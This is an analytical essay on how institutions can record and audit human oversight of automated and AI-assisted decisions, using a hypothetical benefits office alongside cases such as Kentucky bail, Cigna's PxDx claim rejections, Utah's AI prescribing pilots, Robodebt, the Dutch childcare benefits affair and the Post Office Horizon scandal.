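The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst.

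| People answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

The gap between process and outcome accountability is like giving the right answer a 59% chance rather than a 63% chance on every yes-or-no question, and it grew over time. However, forecasters who were accountable for their process wrote explanations that helped other people more. A separate group that was not accountable for anything scored worse, at 0.411, but that comparison is weaker because the groups were not well matched.

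The benefits office can't simply copy the winning arrangement, because official 22 never learns whether the claims she dismissed were correct, whereas every forecaster eventually learned what happened. If the office judged her by the overpayments she found, she could improve her figures by investigating more people. The office would also lose some of the explanations that help colleagues learn. It would do better to judge her by her reasoning on individual claims, and to use outcomes from random audits to judge the whole team and the system.

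### Recording workload and system faults

Recording the conditions in which a person worked can answer part of the crumple-zone objection. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces over-reliance to users, technical design and organisations, so a record that covers only the user leaves out the other two. Green has since made a similar point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

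Suppose a benefits file takes 20 minutes to read properly, and the office gives an official 40 hours for 200 flagged claims. She can read only 120, and an auditor who found the other 80 unread would probably call her careless. If the record also contained her caseload and hours, the auditor could see that no official could have read all 200 in that time, and that the manager would have had to allow about 67 hours.

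The office should also record known faults, with the date it learned of them and whom it told. If the provider had warned in February that employers' reports sometimes reached the wrong person's file, and nobody had told official 22, it would be harder to blame her for trusting the £910 figure on claim 417. Telling her would have been better still, given what Kupfer and colleagues found about warnings of system errors.

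Workload records can become surveillance of staff. The office can avoid most of this by calculating the time available per claim from the staff rota and the length of the queue, instead of logging keystrokes.

### Separating learning from discipline

Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, argued that people who know what their audience wants tend to adopt positions that audience will accept. An official who expects a disciplinary panel to read her explanation has good reason to leave out that she was rushed or guessed. If she does, the office loses the information it most needs to prevent similar mistakes.

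Aviation deals with the problem of blame by keeping some reports away from the people who punish. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The regulator does not use these reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

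A benefits office could ask an outside body to run a similar channel. An official might then admit that on Friday afternoons she accepts every flag because the queue has to be empty by five, which she would never write in a case file. The claimant and the courts could still see the case file. If the claimant in claim 417 complained, the office could explain the mistake, apologise and pay compensation without blaming one official.

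Voluntary reporting would probably work less well here than in aviation. Pilots have a personal interest in safety because they are on the plane, while an official loses nothing when a claimant goes without money for three weeks. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since a rise in reports may mean only that staff trust the reporting system more. Staff will not trust it if managers can work out who wrote a report, which is easy in a small office.

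### Recording the decision to deploy

Green proposes moving the main burden of justification from the official to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

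For the benefits office, this record would name the managers who chose the overpayment model, the alternatives they considered and the caseload they planned for. It should also include a test of officials and the model working together. Elish uses the example of an aircraft's autopilot to explain why testing the model alone is not enough. Regulators certify the autopilot if, among other things, it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't work out what is happening, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to have failed.

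The office could run such a test by mixing 50 invented claims with known errors into a week's work at the normal pace. If officials caught only 10 of the 50, managers would know before launch that a signature gave claimants little protection. They could then allow more time, choose a better tool or abandon the plan.

Managers can treat this record as a formality too, by commissioning an easy test or writing the justification after they have signed the contract. Some may prefer to write nothing, for fear that a record would be used in a lawsuit. Green's requirement for approval before adoption makes both harder, because an agency without credible evidence would not be allowed to use the tool. The requirement would also shift responsibility for errors towards managers. If they knew that officials caught only one error in five and launched the system anyway, they would be responsible for much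 of what the officials missed.

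## Whether a recorded approval shows that a person used judgment

The benefits office will collect thousands of approvals once its system launches, and several of the views described above depend on whether those approvals show that an official used judgment. Administrative lawyers want evidence that the official considered the case. The UK's safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. Sceptics suspect that officials approve many recommendations without using any judgment.

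Their suspicion rests largely on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. People follow advice that other evidence contradicts, and they miss problems that the system does not flag. The students in Skitka's flight simulation did both. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) includes automation bias among the ways clinical AI can fail, such as when clinicians follow false alarms without questioning them. But the numerical triggers it proposes for retraining a system cover only the model's data, accuracy and age, so a hospital that monitored only those numbers would not notice if its doctors stopped checking the system's advice.

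### One agreement rate, very different results

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and three people each review 1,000 of its recommendations. The first catches 80% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations. The second overrides the same number of cases but picks them at random, and the third approves all 1,000.

| | Careful | Random | Approves everything |
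|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 882 | 812 | 900 |
| Correct advice overridden | 18 | 88 | 0 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| **Agreement rate** | **90.2%** | **90.2%** | **100%** |
| **Cases decided wrongly** | **3.8%** | **17.8%** | **10%** |

The careful and random reviewers have the same agreement rate, but the random one leaves almost five times as many cases wrong.

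The possible range is wider still. The AI makes 100 errors, and each reviewer with a 90.2% agreement rate makes 98 overrides. An override of wrong advice removes an error, and an override of correct advice adds one. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the AI's errors, the number of cases decided wrongly is:

100 − 100*c* + (98 − 100*c*) = 198 − 200*c*

With 98 overrides, *c* can be anything from 0 to 0.98, so an agreement rate of 90.2% is compatible with 2 to 198 wrong decisions per 1,000.

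A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might require officials to override at least 5% of recommendations. That could make things worse, because an official who overrides at random to meet the quota does more damage than one who approves everything.

High agreement also becomes harder to interpret as AI systems improve. If the system were right in 99% of 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer would correct 8 of its 10 errors but change about 20 of its 990 correct answers to wrong ones. About 22 cases would end up wrong, compared with 10 if she had approved everything. If she corrects errors and introduces new ones at these rates, she improves the results only when the system is right less than about 97.6% of the time. She might learn to override less often, and her agreement rate would then look much like that of someone who had stopped reading.

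### Agreement that protects the decision-maker

People may also agree with a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky is some of the best evidence for this, because judges there could hear risk scores before they received any recommendations.

After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case, and got a decision within a few minutes. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points, and the officer could tell the judge whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk (fewer than 14 points). It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the scoring stayed the same. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, this one should not have changed their decisions.

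Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Among people at low or moderate risk, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for people at high risk.

Albright isolated the effect on marginal cases by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off, whose risks were almost the same. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" rather than "high". After the law, the gap grew to 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate just above the cut-off.

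Some judges may instead have been reacting to risk levels they had previously ignored, because the same law made it compulsory to consider them. Albright estimated how common this was by looking at the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The change of label there was associated with a gap of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is where Albright's estimate of 30% to 40% comes from.

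A second check supports this. People accused of minor offences who had no risk factors were obviously low-risk, so the label could have given judges little new information. The share of them released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the public blame judges would face if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point to the legislature's advice. The results fit this account, but the study didn't measure blame. Judges may instead have deferred to the legislature's policy, or followed the recommendation because only overriding it required a reason, though a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough. In an undated abstract of the study, Albright attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which also fits these other explanations.

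The estimate for marginal cases is also imprecise, because the data include less than three months from before the law. Judges did not follow the advice automatically, since they required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it. But when a judge followed the advice, the record would look the same whether the judge was convinced by it or just thought following it was safe.

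### Time spent and files opened: the Cigna lawsuits

The time a person spent on a case can sometimes show that they did not read it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims in bulk without opening patients' files. They used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which picks out claims where the treatment does not match preset criteria. According to the report, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Courthouse News, citing ProPublica, reported that one doctor rejected as many as 60,000 claims in a month.

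Cigna disputes this account and called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, Cigna said the review helps pay doctors faster and never denies anyone care because it takes place after treatment. A patient may still face an unexpected bill. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

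The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument, finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also requires a licensed professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity, and the judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

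The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true to decide whether the case could continue, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved as alleged. He dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he allowed them to try again.

Records also helped Cigna. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their challenge to PxDx.

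The case is still at an early stage, and the California court has not yet ruled on how long the doctors spent or what they read. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a schedule under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue on behalf of a larger group. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

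If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the typical patient's file went unread. A longer time would not prove that someone read the file, because staff can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead, since a doctor who spends a minute on each of 10 claims and then rejects another 490 with one click averages 1.2 seconds per claim. The log should therefore record the time spent on each case and whether the person signed it as part of a batch.

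A person who never opened the file may still know something about the case. Allegheny County's hotline workers, for example, learned a good deal by listening to the caller. Some decisions also need very little time, such as rejecting a duplicate of a bill that the insurer has already paid.

### Provisional views

A final decision that matches the advice does not show whether the advice changed the decision. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70% of recommendations the judge had not seen.

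McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, distinguish ignoring advice from complying with it by asking what a person would do with no advice, with advice to act, and with advice not to act. Someone who would make the same decision in all three cases is ignoring the advice, even when they agree with it. Someone who would do whatever the advice recommends is complying. A provisional view records what the person would decide without advice.

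Suppose that, of the 150 flagged claims the benefits office's official investigated, she had chosen 110 before seeing the flag, and 50 of those contained an overpayment. She changed her mind about the other 40 after seeing the flag, and 10 of those contained an overpayment. The flags therefore added 40 investigations with a hit rate of 25%, below the office's threshold of 30%. That would suggest that she defers to the flags too readily, although 40 claims are too few to be sure. If the office had recorded only her final decisions and the outcomes, it would know of 150 agreements and 60 overpayments, but not which investigations the flags had added.

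An official who changes her mind after an AI system flags a case may be deferring to it, or the flag may have led her to a real discrepancy that she had overlooked. Comparing her provisional view with her final decision shows only how she responded to the advice she received, not whether she would have followed the opposite advice just as readily.

Selective agreement can be valuable. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which participants made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants, with different recommendation systems assigned at random. Participants did best when using a system designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure, outperforming both unassisted participants and the best algorithm working alone. Such results seem uncommon. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review in which people assisted by algorithms outperformed both unassisted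 people and algorithms alone in only 16 of 53 articles.

### Planted errors and real errors

Planted errors, like the 50 invented claims suggested earlier, directly test whether an official is paying attention. If she caught 40 of the 50, her true rate of catching errors of that kind would plausibly be between 66% and 90%.

Planted errors test only whether officials catch errors of that kind, and managers will tend to plant errors they have already thought of. Planting also makes errors more common. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes about 10 errors in 1,000 cases, so adding 50 more raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%. People who see errors more often may look harder for them, and the test would then overstate how many they normally catch. The test also needs to include cases where the office knows the advice is correct, because otherwise an official could pass by overriding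 everything.

An institution can avoid these problems by using the AI's real errors and comparing how often a person overrides the AI when it is wrong with how often they do so when it is right. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer overrides 80% of wrong advice and 2% of correct advice, while the random reviewer overrides 9.8% of each.

A scoring fault in Allegheny County made it possible to compare how hotline workers handled calls that the screen had marked "mandatory" correctly and by mistake. Workers turned down the wrongly marked calls somewhat more often, which is evidence that they used some judgment, though they still investigated most of them.

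Few institutions will have such a convenient fault, but they can audit a sample of decisions, starting with overrides. About 82% of the careful reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 10% of the random reviewer's. In a sample of 20 overrides from each, an auditor would expect about 16 of the careful reviewer's to be right and 2 of the random reviewer's. Approvals need a larger sample because the difference is smaller, with about 2% of the careful reviewer's approvals wrong and 10% of the random reviewer's. The auditor still has to check approvals, because someone who approves everything has no overrides.

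This method works only if the auditor can establish the right answer. In the benefits office, an investigation can settle whether there was an overpayment. But two experienced social workers may disagree about whether a child would be safer in care, so an auditor who disagrees with a decision has not necessarily found an error. Whoever rechecks the cases should not see the AI's advice, or they may make the same mistake as the first person.

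### Approving the steps of an agent

With AI agents, the agreement rate also depends on which actions the software asks a person to approve. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times, 95 times to read a file and 5 times to change a record. An official who approves all 95 requests to read files and refuses 2 of the changes has an agreement rate of 98%. Her rate is only 60% on the changes, which are the requests that could hurt somebody. If the developer stopped asking for permission to read files, her overall rate would fall from 98% to 60% without any change in her behaviour.

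An institution should calculate how often people agree with the AI separately for each type of action, and plant test errors among the actions that are hard to reverse. People who receive frequent approval requests may also learn to click without reading. If a log shows 40 approvals in a minute, it is weak evidence that a person supervised the agent, and the institution should redesign the requests.

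### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah uses agreement with doctors to decide how much freedom to give AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

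If the physician disagreed with none of the first 100, what would that establish? When the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If the physician disagreed with about 3% of such prescriptions, the chance of finding no disagreements among the first 100 patients would be about 5%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the physician disagrees with fewer than about 3%, provided that later patients resemble the first 100.

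A record of 100 straight approvals would be limited evidence about the system's errors, because a physician can object only to the errors they notice. The system's true error rate could be nearly 4% if the physician notices 80% of its errors, and about 15% if they notice 20%. If the physician approves everything unread, the approvals put no limit on the error rate.

The physician's approvals also wouldn't show how patients fared, because the physician gives them before anyone knows whether the acne will clear or the skin will react badly. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed. To learn how patients fared, the state would need to follow them for some months and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor.

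The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the pilot's launch. It states that the agreement is not an endorsement, and it does not treat the pilot as proof of safety. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause.

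An earlier pilot shows how a physician could agree with an AI and still miss a harm. In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Deseret News (2026), the company says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A physician who checks only whether a renewal is acceptable could agree with the AI every time and never discover that the patient needs a different drug.

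Reports differ on how many cases are reviewed in the pilot's second stage. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks 10% of cases in the second stage. If the review found no disagreements, 1,000 cases would put the disagreement rate below about 0.3%, while 100 cases would only put it below about 3%.

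A third pilot, with a company called Legion, makes physicians' agreement with the system a formal test. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system is therefore more likely to pass if its reviewers are inattentive. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, a physician who notices 80% of its errors would object about 10 times in the first 250 requests and it would probably fail, whereas one who notices 20% would object two or three times and it would probably pass. Planted errors would show how attentive the reviewers are. Legion must also report complaints and adverse health outcomes every month, which could reveal some harms that the agreement rate misses.

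Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide by itself, but the prescription will still list a Doctronic physician as the prescriber. The name will then no longer show who made the decision. Patients can still use it to identify who is responsible, because the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system causes. But a pharmacist who reads the name may assume that the physician considered the patient's case. To prevent that, the record needs separate fields for the person who is liable and for whoever made the decision, with "no person" as a possible entry in the second.

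## Who can obtain the records and what they have established

The claimant in claim 417 has never seen her record. She received one letter that stopped her payments and another, three weeks later, that restarted them. If she wants to know why, she can ask the office herself or hope that some other forum does. Each forum needs different parts of the record and has its own route to them:

| Forum | What it needs | Main route | Where the route fails |
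|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The facts about her, the reason, and how to challenge it | A request for her personal data; an appeal | She may not know that an AI system was involved |
| Court | Evidence on the disputed point | An order to disclose documents, or a public body's duty of candour | Somebody has to sue, and to know which documents to ask for |
| Regulator | Logs, test results and complaints about the whole system | A statutory demand for information | It has few staff and depends on honest replies |
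| Public auditor | Random samples of cases, costs and results | Statutory access to public bodies' files | Its powers may not reach the provider |
| Internal board | Thresholds, known faults and trends in outcomes | Its authority over managers | Managers choose what to show it |

Under UK or EU data protection law, the claimant should be able to get the two pay figures, the 41% score and official 22's written reason. She can't get other people's files, so she can't tell whether the model flags people like her too often. An auditor could tell from a large enough sample of cases, but would have no particular reason to open hers.

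### When the provider holds the evidence

The office may be unable to answer her even if it wants to. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The provider may have those details, or may have lost them at the last update.

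Providers can also refuse to share details as trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU limited that defence. It held that a person refused a contract based on an automated credit assessment is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see, but a court can't order disclosure of a log that was never kept.

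The benefits office can avoid much of this trouble when it signs the contract. It could require the provider to:

- copy the output, version, settings and threshold for every claim to the office's own storage each day;
- give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version in working order until the time for appeals has passed;
- tell the office about known faults as soon as it finds them;
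- stop deleting records when the office reports a dispute;
- answer courts, regulators and auditors by a fixed deadline, at no extra charge, even after the contract ends.

A small council that buys a standard product may have to accept the provider's terms, so public bodies are more likely to get these clauses if many of them negotiate together.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to find people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

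Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully declared no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would infer $13,000 of undeclared income. The department invited people to prove it wrong and demanded repayment from those who couldn't. Some debts dated back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

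A log of each case would have recorded this calculation in full, but not the person's actual earnings in each fortnight. If the department had checked a random sample of debts against payslips, it would soon have learned how often the average was wrong.

The department also kept legal doubts about averaging from people who needed to know. In 2014 government lawyers had advised that it might be inconsistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) recounts a royal commission's earlier finding that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared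 the other four of corrupt conduct.

The second official left the 2014 advice out of the reply to the Ombudsman's first request. The Ombudsman's office later received the advice, along with a newer, incorrect opinion and, the royal commission found, a false account of why the two differed. The office already had the 2014 advice when the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. According to the Canberra Times, the royal commission thought the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", and that the acting Ombudsman should have confronted the question of legality, for example by getting outside legal advice.

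Some people won their cases at a tribunal, but the rulings had little effect on other people's cases. The department did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have made the rulings public, so by not appealing the department could quietly reject their reasoning and keep averaging income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read one key ruling.

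It took a royal commission to get the fullest record. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents and received over 958,000 documents, but gaps remained. The department had paid the consultancy PwC for a report that PwC never finished. When the anti-corruption investigators demanded any record of an instruction or decision to stop work on it, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction or decision. The investigators referred nobody for prosecution, and key admissions they obtained under compulsion are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

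The best chance to prevent the scheme was in 2015. A better record would probably have helped then, because ministers would have had to approve averaging knowing of legal advice that it might be unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends attaching such advice to budget proposals. It also recommends that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, who would have quickly spotted the division by 26.

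### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

AI caused only part of the harm in the Dutch affair. The tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why a family had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority condemned the use of this factor as discriminatory in 2020. Other families came under suspicion because the tax authority was investigating their childcare agency.

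The reason for the flag was therefore the first thing missing from the records. The authority later withheld much of the information it did have. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received almost entirely blacked-out pages. One of the authority's legal advisers wrote in a 2017 memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the memo did not become public until 2020.

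Better records could have exposed the use of nationality and shown parents what they had to disprove. They would not have protected every parent from repayment demands, because the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not show that they had paid their own €500 share might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld that approach until October 2019, so until then a complete and accurate file would have led to the same demand. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, criticised judges and legislators as well as the tax authority.

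### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office installed in British branches from 1999, was not AI either. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 were based on figures from the faulty system.

A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, from 1984 a party in England and Wales that relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those that wanted this rule abolished, according to the Law Gazette. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove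 that it was.

That safeguard is of little use to a defendant who can't examine the system. The Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's provider, held the evidence of faults. The inquiry's chair concluded that Post Office staff, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as reported in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Fujitsu also held detailed transaction data that might have shown where a shortfall came from, but the Post Office's contract limited how many extracts it could request each year without paying more. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to obtain and disclose such data.

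Horizon recorded false balances, and a hash chain would only have preserved them. But access to Fujitsu's list of known errors could by itself have changed many of the verdicts. A defendant who had the list could have challenged the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly, and the Post Office would then have had to prove that the branch's figures were right.

The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asks how people can contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Lord Beamish describes prosecutions based on Capture, an even older Post Office system that ran from floppy disks. When he first raised these cases, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture.

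The Ministry of Justice has proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by AI, but progress has been slow. After meeting the minister, one peer believed that she would act through court rules instead of legislation. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer. In the United States, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has been considering a rule on machine-learning evidence, and Utah's rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March (Utah Courts, *Rules of Evidence*, 2026).

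### Public registers and published audits

People can't ask for an AI system's records if they don't know the system exists. Canada's federal government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries. The entries came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for internal use, and 24% of entries did not specify the data involved.

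The register describes software better than the work around it. It lists developers and technical capabilities but rarely explains how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some entries call a system a pilot or an experiment, which at least warns readers that it may be unreliable. Others describe error-prone tasks, such as classifying documents, without mentioning any limitations. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

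They studied the register's entries, not how the systems work, so staff may have had training that the register omits. The omissions matter more for some systems than others. A chatbot that searches an agency's manuals may need only a short entry. But the border agency's SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, and a traveller would want to know what an officer does with a flag. The traveller can learn from the register that the tool exists and which agency to ask.

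New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the most-selected group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the summary doesn't show whether recruiters followed the tool's recommendations or whether the candidates it selected became good employees.

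Few employers publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so an employer with poor results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

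Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. This is a good reason to have a second oversight body check the first, and to require employers to file a declaration even when they think they are exempt.

### Reasons to keep less

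Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and most of the benefits office's records will never matter to anyone. But disputes can surface late, as they did over Robodebt and Capture. The office could keep every record until the time for appeals has passed, suspend deletion of any that someone disputes, and keep a random 50 in every 1,000 for several years with the names removed. That sample would almost certainly include an example of a fault that affected one claim in ten, but it would have about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affected one in a hundred.

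Legal privilege keeps lawyers' advice confidential, which is useful because officials who fear disclosure may not ask whether a plan is lawful. But it also means an institution can know about a problem for years while the people affected do not. Some of the Australian departments' legal advice stayed in draft, so the royal commission recommended that they either finalise a draft within three months or record why they had not. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but refused the commission's further call to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

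The prospect of a lawsuit can also discourage people from writing things down. In 2013 the Post Office began a weekly call about problems with Horizon. A barrister heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes, and he warned the Post Office in writing that it had a duty to record and keep such material. His advice, which the judgment in *Hamilton* quotes, later helped the people the Post Office had prosecuted.

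### Remedies for missing records

*Independent custody* means giving copies of the records to an outside body, so that the institution can't alter or lose them. The custodian must have no stake in the result. Fujitsu was independent of the Post Office, but it had its own reputation to protect. Custody could have exposed the 2014 legal advice in Australia only if the rules had required officials to deposit it along with the logs.

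*Fixed retention periods* are easier to enforce, since an auditor can check whether last year's records are still there, but the right length is hard to choose. Six months, the AI Act's minimum for most logs, would not help someone contest a debt notice about income from five years earlier. A sensible minimum is the time the institution has to pursue the person plus the time the person has to appeal. An office that wanted to delete its records earlier would then have to shorten the period in which it pursues debts.

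*Adverse inferences* let a court assume that missing evidence would have hurt whoever failed to produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. In US federal civil cases, however, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. That intent is hard to prove when software deletes logs on a schedule.

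Adverse inferences also help only people who go to court, which few claimants would do over three weeks' benefits. They do little about records that nobody made, unless a law required someone to make them, so legislators would need to list the required fields before courts could punish their absence.

Under a simpler rule for benefit decisions, an office that can't produce the required record would lose the appeal. Some people would keep money they weren't entitled to. Britain's 1984 rule on computer evidence drew a similar objection, that prosecutions could fail on technicalities. The benefit rule would be fairer to the office if it applied only when the claimant disputes a specific fact or step, and only to records the office was legally required to keep. The claimant in claim 417 could then dispute the £910, and the office would have to show where the figure came from.
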